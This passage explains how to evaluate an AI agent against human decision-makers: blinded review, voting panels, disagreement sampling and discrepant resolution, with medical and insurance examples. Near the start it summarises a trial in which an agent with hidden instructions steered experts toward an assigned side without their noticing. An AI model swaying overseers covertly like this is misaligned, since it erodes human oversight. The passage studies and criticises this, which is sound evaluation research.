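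A support desk can easily make the same mistake. If a team leader opens the live ticket and sees "approved, $120" before being asked whether the agent was right to refuse, the leader will be biased toward the employee's decision.

The agent's reasoning could give the agent an advantage in the same way. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

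For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article on the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports that analysts chose the agent's assigned side 86% of the time, when they would have done so about half the time without its influence. It presents this as a problem for human oversight, because people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

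The trial studied analysts working with an agent, not adjudicators ruling on its decisions. The analysts spent about an hour with the agent, while an adjudicator might spend two minutes on its note. Neither option was wrong, so analysts who followed the agent did not make an error. The agent's effect on the final recommendation, whether to expand the programme or end it, was smaller and statistically uncertain (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). Still, if an agent can sway experts this much in their own field, it seems unwise to show adjudicators its arguments before they have formed a view.

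Two other findings suggest that deciding first may not fully protect the adjudicator from the agent's influence. When the agent leaned against the side an analyst had already taken, the rate of switching rose by 53 percentage points. When the analysts later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. An adjudicator's written reason may therefore not reveal that the agent's note persuaded them.

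The review software should lock the adjudicator's first decision before it shows the agent's reasoning or the employee's notes. Hiding only one of these would let the other side's arguments influence that decision. The reasoning can be useful afterward, since the agent may have noticed a delivery date that the adjudicator overlooked. An adjudicator who then changes their decision should keep both versions on record and cite the fact in the file that led to the change.

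### Two votes, three votes or a discussion

A single adjudicator costs less than a panel, but the answer key then depends heavily on who that person is. In the nerve-block study, the three experts were unanimous in only 70 of the 115 cases. One expert dissented from the majority in 8 cases, another in 17 and the third in 20, so an answer key based on one expert's labels would have differed from the majority's in 7% to 17% of cases. All three had worked from short written definitions, with no example pictures, practice cases or meeting to settle how to apply them. A company can do better by having its adjudicators judge twenty old tickets separately and then compare their judgments before the review starts.

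Several votes help if the adjudicators' mistakes are independent. Suppose each adjudicator picks the right side of a two-way dispute 85% of the time. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.939.$$

A third adjudicator is needed only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third vote could not change the result. The first two agree in 74.5% of cases ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$), so calling in a third only for the rest gives the same 93.9% accuracy with an average of 2.26 reviews per case. For 140 disputed tickets, that means about 316 reviews instead of 420. The third adjudicator should decide without seeing how the other two voted.

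The benefit of a majority vote depends heavily on the adjudicators making errors independently. If an out-of-date training manual taught all three the same wrong reading of the gift card rule, they will all make the same mistake and the vote won't correct it.

Majority voting also gets harder when there are more than two possible verdicts. One adjudicator may choose "A wrong", another "both acceptable" and a third "ambiguous rule", leaving no majority. Discussion can settle such a case, and it corrects oversights better than voting does. If only one of the three noticed that the customer wrote on day 29 and the ticket sat unread until day 33, the other two would outvote that person, but in a discussion they can check the date and change their minds.

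However, discussion gives extra influence to whoever is most senior or stubborn, and takes several highly paid people away from their work at once. It also turns three opinions into one, so nobody can later see how close the case was. It is probably best to collect independent written votes first, discuss only the cases they leave undecided, and keep the original votes on file. If competent adjudicators still disagree after discussion, the problem may be the rule they are applying.

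### The eye clinic in Münster

Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) carried out a blind review similar to the one described above in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*. Their patients had a form of macular degeneration in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. At each check-up, a specialist decides whether to inject a drug into the eye or keep monitoring, based largely on whether a cross-sectional scan of the retina shows that fluid has collected.

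The researchers ran an AI system called deepeye on scans from 429 examinations of 247 patients in 2024. It gave each scan a score from 0 to 100 and recommended an injection for scores of 50 or more. The developer had set this cut-off beforehand, and the researchers did not adjust the software to their data. Because the system worked on past cases, it could not have influenced the specialists.

The AI saw only the current scan, while the specialists could also consult earlier scans where available, the patient's eyesight, the treatment history and the notes. The AI and the specialists made the same decision in 357 cases (83.2%). In 39 of the 72 disputed cases, only the specialist chose to inject, and in the other 33 only the AI did.

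All 72 cases went to three senior retina specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, who saw neither the AI's output nor the original decision. They judged each case first from the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and finally with the full clinical record. Their answer with the full record counted as correct. If they disagreed, they settled the case in a consensus conference. They also rechecked 25 agreed cases.

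| Cases | Seniors upheld the specialist | Seniors reversed the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 72 disputed | 60 | 12 |
| 25 agreed and rechecked | 24 | 1 |
| 332 agreed, not rechecked | – | – |

Because there were only two options, reversing the specialist in a disputed case meant siding with the AI, so the AI was right in 12 of 72 disputes (17%). In the one case where the specialist and the AI agreed but the decision was changed, both had been wrong.

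If the 332 agreed cases that nobody rechecked count as correct, the specialists were right in 416 of 429 cases, or 97.0%. The paper gives their accuracy as 93.2%, which would require about 29 wrong decisions instead of 13. The counts are safer to use because they fit most of the paper's other results. On the same assumption, the AI was right in 368 cases, or 85.8%, although the paper's count at the original cut-off is 367.

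An employee who wins five disputes out of six looks far better than the machine. But the three levels of information, together with the seniors' notes on causes, help to separate bad judgement from missing information. The AI made 61 errors by the seniors' standard, 60 in disputed cases and one in an agreed case. The paper sorts the same number of errors using a slightly lower cut-off of 48.75:

- In 14, the seniors had found a reason unrelated to signs of active disease in the scan, such as a patient refusing treatment, a departure from the treatment schedule or eyesight too poor to benefit. The researchers set apart 17 examinations on such grounds, and the AI had been right about the other three.
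- Another 19 had a poor image (12 cases) or needed information that the AI did not have. Six of these required a comparison with earlier scans, and one required the patient's history.
- That leaves 28. The paper puts 27 cases down to signs in the scan that the AI underestimated or misread, mostly fluid.

Fewer than half of the AI's errors were therefore clear misreadings of the information it was given. More training on scans might fix those errors, but it would not provide the information that a patient had refused the injection.

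Setting aside the 19 cases raised the AI's measured accuracy from 88.6% to 92.9%. The higher figure favors the AI, because all 19 were cases it had got wrong. Most agreed cases never went to the seniors, so nobody looked for blurry scans on which the AI happened to be right. A company that attributes its agent's lost disputes to "different information" should look for the same gaps among the agreed cases before quoting the higher score.

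The study covers one clinic and one brand of scanner, and the three seniors are among the paper's authors. Rothaus and colleagues also studied eye injections, where seniors can look at the same scan again months later, while a refund specialist cannot always reconstruct a phone call. The 17% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for a support desk, but the method carries over well.

### Checking whether the adjudicators could tell

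A review can be blind on paper while the adjudicators recognise the agent's decisions at a glance. The simplest check is to ask them to guess. For each case they answer "agent", "employee" or "don't know", and the company calculates Bang's blinding index, a measure from clinical trials:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

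An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses cancel out, as they would if the adjudicators could not tell the sources apart. An index of 1 means they identify the source every time, and −1 means they are wrong every time, so they can tell the two sources apart but have the labels swapped. Researchers commonly regard values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues used this test in a trial with newborns' brain scans (*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, 2025). For each case, three senior radiologists received diagnostic material prepared by either an AI system or a junior radiologist, chosen at random. They guessed the source and then made their own diagnosis. Over 1,519 readings, they guessed right 407 times (26.8%) and wrong 378 times (24.9%), and were unsure 734 times (48.3%).

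The researchers calculated the index separately for each source and reported 0.007 for the AI's material and −0.031 for the junior radiologists'. The overall tally of right and wrong guesses fits these values only if the second is positive, so the minus sign is probably a convention or a slip, but both values are very close to zero with either sign.

In the trial's main result, the seniors changed the initial diagnosis in 5.5% of the AI's cases and 20.7% of the juniors'. Since they evidently could not tell which diagnoses came from the AI, this difference more likely reflects the quality of the diagnoses than deference to the AI. Deference is harder to rule out in a study at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, because its adjudicators worked unblinded.

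In the paired review of refunds, the company need only ask adjudicators, for each ticket, whether A or B came from the agent. If they answer correctly on 90 of 200 tickets, wrongly on 50 and "don't know" on 60, the index is (90 − 50)/200, or 0.2, at the edge of the usual range. The company should also calculate the index for each adjudicator, because if one always identifies the agent and another always picks the wrong answer, their scores average to zero, the same as if neither could tell.

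Lin and colleagues had the seniors guess the source before diagnosing, which may encourage them to think about it while they judge. Asking after the verdict avoids this, but some adjudicators will then assume that the decision they thought was worse came from the machine. Asking afterwards is probably still better, provided adjudicators also say what gave the source away. The coordinator can then remove such cues, for example a quoted rule number, before the next batch.

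### When the adjudicator is wrong

Adjudicators make mistakes too, and these distort the score even if they favour nobody. Suppose the agent is in fact right in 67% of two-way disputes, close to the earlier example of a 95% accurate agent and 90% accurate employees. The adjudicator picks the right side 85% of the time, whichever side that is. The agent wins a dispute if it is right and the adjudicator sees this, or if it is wrong and the adjudicator does not:

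$$0.67 \times 0.85 + 0.33 \times 0.15 = 0.619.$$

The agent wins only about 62% of disputes, five points fewer than it should. Random mistakes always pull the result towards 50%, because the side that is right more often has more to lose from them:

| Adjudicator's accuracy | Disputes the agent wins |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 93.9% (majority of three) | 65% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% |

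If the adjudicator is right more than half the time, random mistakes shrink the better side's apparent lead but do not, on average, reverse it.

A company that knows its adjudicators' accuracy, $q$, can undo the effect. If the agent wins a share $w$ of disputes, its true share is

$$\frac{w - (1 - q)}{2q - 1},$$

which turns 61.9% back into 67%. The correction also enlarges the uncertainty. With 140 disputes, the 62% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and after the correction this grows to more than 11.

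The formula fails if the adjudicator's mistakes mostly favour one side. If the agent is right in 67 of 100 disputes and the adjudicator again makes 15 mistakes, the agent wins 52 disputes when every mistake favours the employee and 82 when every mistake favours the agent. The adjudicator is 85% accurate in both cases, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't show the bias. With 20 mistakes that all favour the employee, the agent would win only 47 disputes and look worse than the employees, although it was right twice as often.

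A consistent bias does not average out over more tickets. Adding adjudicators does not help either if they are biased in the same direction on the same cases. The Greek teachers' reluctance to correct a harsh AI mark was a bias of this kind.

To check whether adjudicators are biased towards one side, the coordinator can mix in some tickets whose answers are certain, such as a gift card refund covered by a rule with no exceptions. The agent should be right in half of these tickets and the employee in the other half. If adjudicators rule correctly on 38 of the 40 tickets the employee should win but only 30 of the 40 the agent should win, they are biased towards the employee. Planted tickets tend to be easier than real disputes, so they will make adjudicators look more accurate than they are, but a large difference between the two halves is still a sign of possible bias.

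Blinding prevents bias towards the agent or the employee as such, but not towards a kind of decision. An adjudicator who dislikes exceptions will favour refusals, so if the agent refuses more often than the employees do, it will keep winning even though the adjudicator does not know which decisions are the agent's. The planted tickets should therefore also include some where the shop clearly owed a refund and some where it clearly did not.

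## Which cases have to be reviewed?

A hypothetical insurer has its AI agent assess the same 10,000 claims as its claims staff, without showing staff the agent's decisions. The agent and staff disagree on 1,400 claims. At ten minutes a claim, one adjudicator would need roughly a working year to review all 10,000, so the insurer has to choose which ones to review.

The insurer only has to review the claims on which the agent and the staff disagree to find out which of them is more accurate, and by how many percentage points. It must also review some of the claims on which they agree if it wants to know how accurate either of them is.

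### Why agreed cases cancel out

Number the cases from 1 to $n$. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the agent is right on case $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $E_i$ be the same for the employee. The agent's accuracy minus the employees' accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (A_i - E_i).$$

On an agreed case both made the same decision, so both are right or both are wrong, and $A_i - E_i$ is 0 either way. A disputed case adds 1 if only the agent is right, subtracts 1 if only the employee is right, and adds nothing if neither is. If $b$ is the number of disputes that only the agent got right and $c$ the number that only the employee got right, then

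$$\text{difference in accuracy} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

The insurer's adjudicators review 200 disputes, picked at random. The agent is right in 120, the employee in 60, and neither in 20, for example because both paid the wrong amount. The agent is therefore right in 60 more disputes than the employee, which is 30% of the sample. Disputes make up 14% of all claims, so across all claims the agent is ahead by $0.30 \times 0.14$, or 4.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points.

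Machine-learning researchers use the same fact to reduce the number of labels they need. According to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023), almost all algorithms in one family essentially request labels only where two candidate models disagree.

The proof holds only if decisions counted as "agreed" match on everything the adjudicator scores. If the matching rule checks only whether a claim was approved, but the adjudicator also judges the amount, a claim that the agent would settle at $900 and the employee at $1,400 counts as agreed, even though one may be right and the other wrong. The adjudicator must also hold both sides to the same standard. If it judges each side by what that side knew, two identical approvals can be sound for the employee, who saw photographs of the damage, and unsound for the agent, which did not.

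### Why each side's own accuracy needs agreed cases

From the disputes alone, the insurer knows that the agent is right on about 840 of the 1,400 disputed claims, but not how often it is right on the other 8,600. The agent's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 8.4%, if every agreed decision is wrong, to 94.4%, if every one is right. People tend to quote the high end, but assuming that every agreed decision is right is as extreme as assuming that every one is wrong, which nobody believes.

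So the adjudicators also review 200 randomly chosen agreed claims, and find 10 wrong. Each reviewed dispute stands for 7 claims (1,400 / 200) and each reviewed agreed claim for 43 (8,600 / 200). Multiplying by these weights gives the estimate for the whole run:

| | Claims | Reviewed | Weight | Agent right | Employee right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 8,600 | 200 | 43 | 190 × 43 = 8,170 | 190 × 43 = 8,170 |
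| Disputed | 1,400 | 200 | 7 | 120 × 7 = 840 | 60 × 7 = 420 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 9,010 (90.1%) | 8,590 (85.9%) |

If the insurer had assumed that the agent and the employees were right whenever they agreed on a claim, it would have reported accuracy of 94.4% for the agent and 90.2% for the employees. Both figures are 4.3 points too high, but the gap between them is still 4.2 points.

Including the agreed claims does change the ratio of their mistakes, though. On the disputed claims alone, the agent makes about 560 mistakes and the employees about 980, so a vendor could advertise 43% fewer errors. The agreed claims add about 430 mistakes to each side, so the agent's total is about 990 and the employees' about 1,410, or 30% fewer errors for the agent. A company that wants to quote a ratio, or to promise a regulator an error rate below some limit, cannot skip the agreed claims.

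Forgetting the weights is the opposite error, and a worse one. Across all 400 reviewed claims, the agent was right on 310 (77.5%) and the employee on 250 (62.5%). Both rates are far too low and the 15-point gap between them is too large, only because disputes make up half of the reviewed claims but 14% of the real workload.

Disagreement sampling means sending disputed cases to adjudication at a higher rate than agreed ones. If 400 claims were instead drawn at random from all 10,000, only about 56 would be disputes, and the margin on the gap would be about 3.5 points instead of 1.7. Adjudicators would have to review nearly 1,600 randomly drawn claims to reduce the margin to 1.7. The margin on the agent's accuracy is a little under 3 points with either design, so in this example disagreement sampling doesn't make that estimate less precise.

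Agreed and disputed claims should reach the adjudicators mixed together. An adjudicator who knows that a claim is agreed will be inclined to accept the shared decision without checking it carefully. Seeing two identical decisions side by side also reveals the agreement, which is another reason to have adjudicators record their own decision before they see the other two.

Some of the 10 errors found in agreed claims will be mistakes by the adjudicators. A second adjudicator should recheck those 10 and a random sample of the 190 claims that the first adjudicator upheld. Rechecking only the 10 could lower the error count but not raise it, because nobody would be looking for errors among the 190.

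### Discrepant resolution

Medical laboratories have often presumed that agreed cases are right, a practice called discrepant resolution. A laboratory runs a new test and an established one on the same samples. Where the two tests disagree, it runs a third to see which was right. It then corrects the established test's results accordingly and compares the new test with the corrected results.

FDA rejects this practice in its 2007 guidance, calling it "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an unreliable comparison test. The guidance works through an invented study of 220 people in which the true answer is known for everyone. The two tests agree on 211 people and disagree on 9. Of those 9, the new test is right on 8 and the established test on 1. But on 7 of the 211 agreed results, both tests are wrong. These are the results with and without that knowledge, with the accuracies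 and error counts worked out from FDA's figures:

| | Truth known for all 220 | Only the 9 disputes resolved |
|---|---|---|
| New test right | 212 (96.4%) | 219 (99.5%) |
| Established test right | 205 (93.2%) | 212 (96.4%) |
| Difference | 7 people | 7 people |
| Mistakes, new test against established | 8 against 15 | 1 against 8 |
| People with the condition whom the new test detects | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) |

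The last row would matter most to a patient. The new test misses seven people with the condition, but discrepant resolution reveals only one of these misses, because the established test also missed the other six people.

FDA writes that resolving only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more. The proof above still holds, because FDA is discussing sensitivity and specificity, which are a test's accuracy among people who have the condition and among those who don't. Calculating these requires knowing how many people are in each group, and most of those people are in the agreed cases. The difference in overall accuracy, 7 in 220, can be calculated from the nine disputes.

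FDA also points out that replacing the third test with a coin flip would still improve the apparent result, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. In the insurer's shadow run, suppose an adjudicator tossed a coin for each of the 1,400 disputes and changed the employee's decision to match the agent's whenever it landed heads. The agreement rate would rise from 86% to about 93%.

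FDA accepts a design that applies the reference standard to all disagreements and a random sample of agreements, if the calculation adjusts for the uneven sampling. The agency recommends consulting one of its statisticians first.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report disputes without misusing them. It compared a new test for 22 viruses and bacteria with an established one. The tests gave 86 conflicting results, and an independent laboratory retested all of them with a third product, without knowing the earlier results. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31.

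The researchers published these counts without reclassifying any samples. They had used the third test only on disputed samples, and it could also be wrong. For the common cold viruses, the new test detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established test had found in newly collected samples, or 91.5%. Correcting the disputes by the third test's results would have changed that to 174 of 177, or 98.3%. The new test's manufacturer funded the study and employs four of its authors, so it had good reason to prefer the second figure.

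The same issue arises in evaluations of language models. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* tested whether models could read cancer patients' scan reports as reliably as people. To check the answer key, senior oncologists blindly reviewed every case where one model, gpt-oss:120b, disagreed with it. They upheld the key in 50 of the 64 disagreements about whether the cancer had responded to treatment. Changing the other 14 answers allowed the model to pass a test of whether it was no worse than people, which it had failed against the original key. The key probably did contain mistakes, but reviewing only disagreements can find just the mistakes that count against the model, not those it shares. The revised result therefore overstates the model's performance by an unknown amount.

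Reviewing some agreed cases may not remove the bias if the adjudicator is also unreliable. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference. It notes that several researchers have proposed adding a sample of agreed cases to discrepant resolution, but that research is still needed on whether this removes or even reduces the bias.

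In the Münster eye-clinic study by Rothaus and colleagues, a recheck of 25 agreed cases found one shared error. If the 25 were a fair sample, that rate suggests about 14 errors among all 357 agreed cases. This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.1% to 20%, or from the one known error to about 73.

| Errors among the 357 agreed cases | Specialists' accuracy | AI's accuracy | Gap |
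|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the one found) | 97.0% | 85.8% | 11.2 points |
| 14 (best guess) | 93.9% | 82.8% | 11.2 points |
| 73 (upper limit) | 80.2% | 69.0% | 11.2 points |

The specialists' lead is secure, but both accuracy figures are uncertain. Reviewing 25 cases is too few to rule out a serious problem, even if none of them is wrong. If $k$ reviews find no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is roughly $3/k$, so 25 such reviews would only show that the error rate is below about 12%. To lower that limit to 2%, the seniors would need to review 150 cases without finding an error.

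### A weighted review in home care

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, used disagreement sampling on real business decisions. When a home-care agency needs a caregiver for a client's shift, a language model goes through the candidates one at a time and decides whether to contact them. Wang had trained a smaller, cheaper model on 11,621 of these decisions and wanted to know whether it was good enough to replace the original model. A human adjudicated the disagreements between the two models.

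The two models disagreed on 77 of 880 test cases. A professional scheduler, who did not know which model had made which decision, reviewed all 77. The scheduler also reviewed 115 cases on which the models agreed: 49 of the 235 that both had rejected and 66 of the 568 that both had approved. Splitting the agreed cases makes sense because wrong approvals and wrong rejections are different mistakes and may not be equally common. To represent all 880 cases, each dispute counts once, each reviewed agreed rejection about 4.8 times, and each reviewed agreed approval about 8.6 times.

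The scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the production model 29 times. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time if neither model were better. After weighting, the small model was right in 88.8% of cases and the production model in 86.6%, a gap of 2.2 points. The disputes alone give the same gap, since (48 − 29)/880 is 2.2%.

If Wang had assumed that the models were right whenever they agreed, the small model would have scored 96.7% and the production model 94.5%. The weighted figures imply that both models were wrong on about 70 of the 803 agreed cases. These make up well over half of the small model's mistakes, and a review of only the disputed cases would have missed them all. The small model had learned from the production model, so it is unsurprising that they shared so many errors.

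Wang also reran the production model on 150 of its recorded cases. It repeated its earlier decision in only 72.7% of them (95% interval 65% to 79%). The small model matched the recorded decisions 91.3% of the time, so it reproduced them more often than the production model did.

If an agent gives a different decision on a quarter of cases when it is run on the same cases again, some of its disputes with employees in a shadow run are due to chance and might not recur in another run. It is worth running the agent on the same claim several times before blaming a dispute on either side's judgement. If it refuses the claim in three runs and approves it in two, the problem is inconsistency, and retraining it on the right answer to that claim may not help.

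The 48–29 verdict is weaker than it looks because it comes from one scheduler and the statistical analysis assumes that cases from the same agency are unrelated. Wang also notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than language models do, even when all the candidates are suitable, so some of the "wrong" approvals may only reflect that habit. The small model had not yet handled live traffic.

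### How many disputes are enough?

McNemar's test shows whether a lead among disputed cases could easily be luck. It uses only the cases where exactly one side is right. If neither side is better, each of these cases is like a coin toss, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. Two methods are both right on 7 and both wrong on 4. The new method alone is right on 8, and the old one alone on 1. The test uses only those last 9 problems. Nine tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, in 20 out of 512 sequences, or 3.9%. In the insurer's review, the split is 120 to 60, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about once in 100,000 tries.

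The test has to use verdicts about who was right. In Münster, Rothaus and colleagues applied it to the original decisions and found no significant imbalance, which shows only that the specialists and the AI chose to inject about equally often. When the seniors judged who was right, their verdicts split 60 to 12.

The same reasoning gives the number of reviews to plan for. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula. Applied to disputed cases only, with $p_A$ the share in which the agent is right and $p_E$ the share in which the employee is, it becomes

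$$\text{reviews} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\,p_A + p_E - (p_A - p_E)^2\,\right]}{(p_A - p_E)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real. With disputes at 14% of claims and neither side right in a tenth of them:

| Agent right / employee right | Lead over all claims | Disputes to review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% | 4.2 points | about 70 |
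| 55% / 35% | 2.8 points | about 170 |
| 50% / 40% | 1.4 points | about 700 |
| 47.5% / 42.5% | 0.7 points | about 2,800 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of disputes to review. The last row requires twice as many disputes as the insurer has. The insurer could still review all 1,400 and learn who did better on these claims, but it could not be confident that the same side would do better on next year's.

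Comparing two deciders on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. Across 40 pairs of language models, Kotawala found that this number was a median of 2.15 times smaller than the number given by a formula for separate samples. Kotawala also warns that a shortcut with popular sample-size calculators gives about half the right number. In one example, it gives 515 cases instead of 1,028.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and claims often are not. If 60 of the 200 reviewed disputes come from one hailstorm, and the agent misread the same policy clause in all of them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 60. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between test questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring pairs in a top-ten ranking that the data could not reliably separate rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9. The insurer should check whether its result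 still holds after leaving out any one event, employee or claim type.

### When some mistakes cost more

Accuracy counts a wrongly refused $80 claim and a wrongly paid $20,000 claim as one mistake each. A random sample also ignores the size of the claims, so it may contain very few large ones. If 100 of the insurer's 1,400 disputes concern large claims, a random sample of 200 would include about 14 of them, too few to draw conclusions about large claims.

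The insurer can instead review all 100 large disputes, with a weight of 1, and 100 of the 1,300 small ones, with a weight of 13. Suppose the agent is right in 40 of the large disputes and the employee in 55, while in the small ones reviewed the agent is right in 62 and the employee in 28. The weighted totals are 846 disputes for the agent and 419 for the employees, so the agent is still about 4.3 points more accurate. But if a mistake costs $20,000 on a large claim and $300 on a small one, the agent's extra mistakes on large claims cost $300,000, while its fewer mistakes on small ones save about $133,000. The insurer should probably give the agent only the small claims.

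This design makes the overall figure less precise. The margin of error on the gap grows from about 1.7 points to about 2.3, because each small dispute reviewed now represents 13 claims. The weights also work only if the insurer fixes the sampling rates beforehand and picks cases at random within each group, so any cases a team leader adds by hand because they seem interesting can't be weighted.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) distinguishes samples meant for measuring a model from samples meant for improving it. Samples for measurement are drawn most heavily from cases where the model's performance is most uncertain, while samples for improvement are drawn from cases the model would learn most from. A set of failures chosen because they are useful for training is therefore a bad basis for estimating an error rate.

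Agreed cases also cancel out in a comparison of costs, provided the same wrong decision costs the same whoever makes it. The same is true for any score that is a sum over individual cases. Some popular scores are not sums of this kind, and for these, reviewing only the disputed cases can even fail to show whether the agent or the human scored higher.

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this for F1, a score often used for rare events such as fraud. For fraud, F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent with the share of fraudulent cases that are flagged. Put in terms of fraud, the paper's example has ten claims, four of them fraudulent. Both systems flag three of the claims and clear four others. The first system flags the remaining three and the second clears them, and only one of those three is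 fraudulent. The second system is therefore ahead on accuracy by one claim in ten, wherever the other three frauds fall among the seven claims on which the systems agree.

If those three frauds are the claims that both systems flagged, the F1 scores are 0.80 for the first system and 0.86 for the second. If they are among the four that both cleared, the scores are 0.20 and 0, so the first system is better. In tests on pairs of real models, either model could still have been better by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of comparisons after the disputes were settled. Labeling a few agreed cases usually resolved this. With 500 cases per comparison and about 55 disputes, choosing a model within 0.01 of the better one took an average of only 20 further labels. The guarantee applies only to the cases being compared, and only if every label is correct.

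Agreed cases also matter if the insurer plans to let the agent decide only the claims it is most confident about. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared models on nine datasets, using both accuracy and a score that penalises a mistake more heavily the more confident the model was. In 108 comparisons, labelling the disagreements settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on the second score, because two agents can make the same decisions and still differ in which of their mistakes they were confident about.

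### Can statistics replace the adjudicator?

Reviewers can skip the agreed cases if they take one side's accuracy from an earlier source. If last year's audit found that the insurer's staff were right on 85.9% of claims, adding the 4.2-point gap gives 90.1% for the agent. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) uses this method to compare an old and an updated model at the medical-device company Medtronic. Both models screen recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. Experts reviewed only the 307 recordings, out of 4,302, on which the models disagreed.

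The borrowed figure can be out of date. An earlier study had found that the old model correctly dismissed 72.7% of false alarms, but when experts reviewed every recording in a fresh set of 1,372, the figure was 81.4%. The estimate for the updated model was still close, at 87.5% against 88.9% in the fresh set. This was because the starting figure was too low and the implied improvement was too large, at about 15 points against 7.5 in the fresh set, and the two errors happened to offset each other. They may not do so for an insurer whose audit predates a change in its rules.

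Other methods use no adjudicator. The best known is Dawid and Skene's (1979), which estimates the error rates of several people judging the same cases when nobody knows the right answers. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, the method estimates how common each answer is and a table of errors for each judge.

With three deciders and yes-or-no claims, a simple version fits on one line. Suppose each decider is equally accurate on valid and invalid claims and their mistakes are independent. For each pair, take twice their agreement rate minus 1, and call it $r$. It equals the product of the two deciders' own values of "twice accuracy minus 1". For an agent (A) and two employees (E and F), it follows that

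$$(2 \times \text{agent's accuracy} - 1)^2 = \frac{r_{AE}\; r_{AF}}{r_{EF}}.$$

Suppose agent A is right 95% of the time, employee E 90% and employee F 80%. A and E agree on 86% of claims, A and F on 77%, and E and F on 74%. Putting $r_{AE} = 0.72$, $r_{AF} = 0.54$ and $r_{EF} = 0.48$ into the formula gives the agent's accuracy as 95%, without anyone having checked a claim.

Now suppose that the two employees learned the job from the same person and share some mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of claims instead of 74%. Nobody's accuracy has changed:

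| | True accuracy | Estimate, independent mistakes | Estimate, employees share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| First employee | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Second employee | 80% | 80% | 84% |

The method treats the employees' shared mistakes as shared knowledge, so it ranks the agent below the first employee. Only six points of extra agreement were enough to produce this ranking.

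Shared mistakes are also common among AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labeled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much training material that it is not safe to assume their mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, Dawid and Skene's method cannot produce a single answer, and one can only calculate a range.

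The Hui and Walter method, which is popular in veterinary medicine, needs only two deciders, but it also needs two groups of cases. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the conditions: the true share of positive cases must differ between the groups, each decider must be as accurate in one group as in the other, and mistakes must again be independent. An insurer could try the method on travel and motor claims if valid claims are more common in one than the other, but it would have to assume that the agent is exactly as accurate on motor claims as on travel claims.

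These conditions fail in practice. A study of a parasite test in African livestock, *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, planned to use live and slaughtered animals as its two groups. But infection was about equally common in both, so the researchers merged them and relied partly on prior assumptions about one test's accuracy. The method also needs a lot of data. For a cattle tuberculosis test that detects 70% of infections, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would give an estimate of that rate accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

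A model can fit the data well even if its assumptions are wrong. FDA and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues both warn that different models of this kind can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. FDA advises reporting the results under several sets of assumptions. The insurer can go further and compare those results with its 400 adjudicated claims. If a model estimates the agent's accuracy at 94% and the weighted review estimates it at 90.1%, the most likely explanation is that the agent and the staff are making some of the same mistakes.

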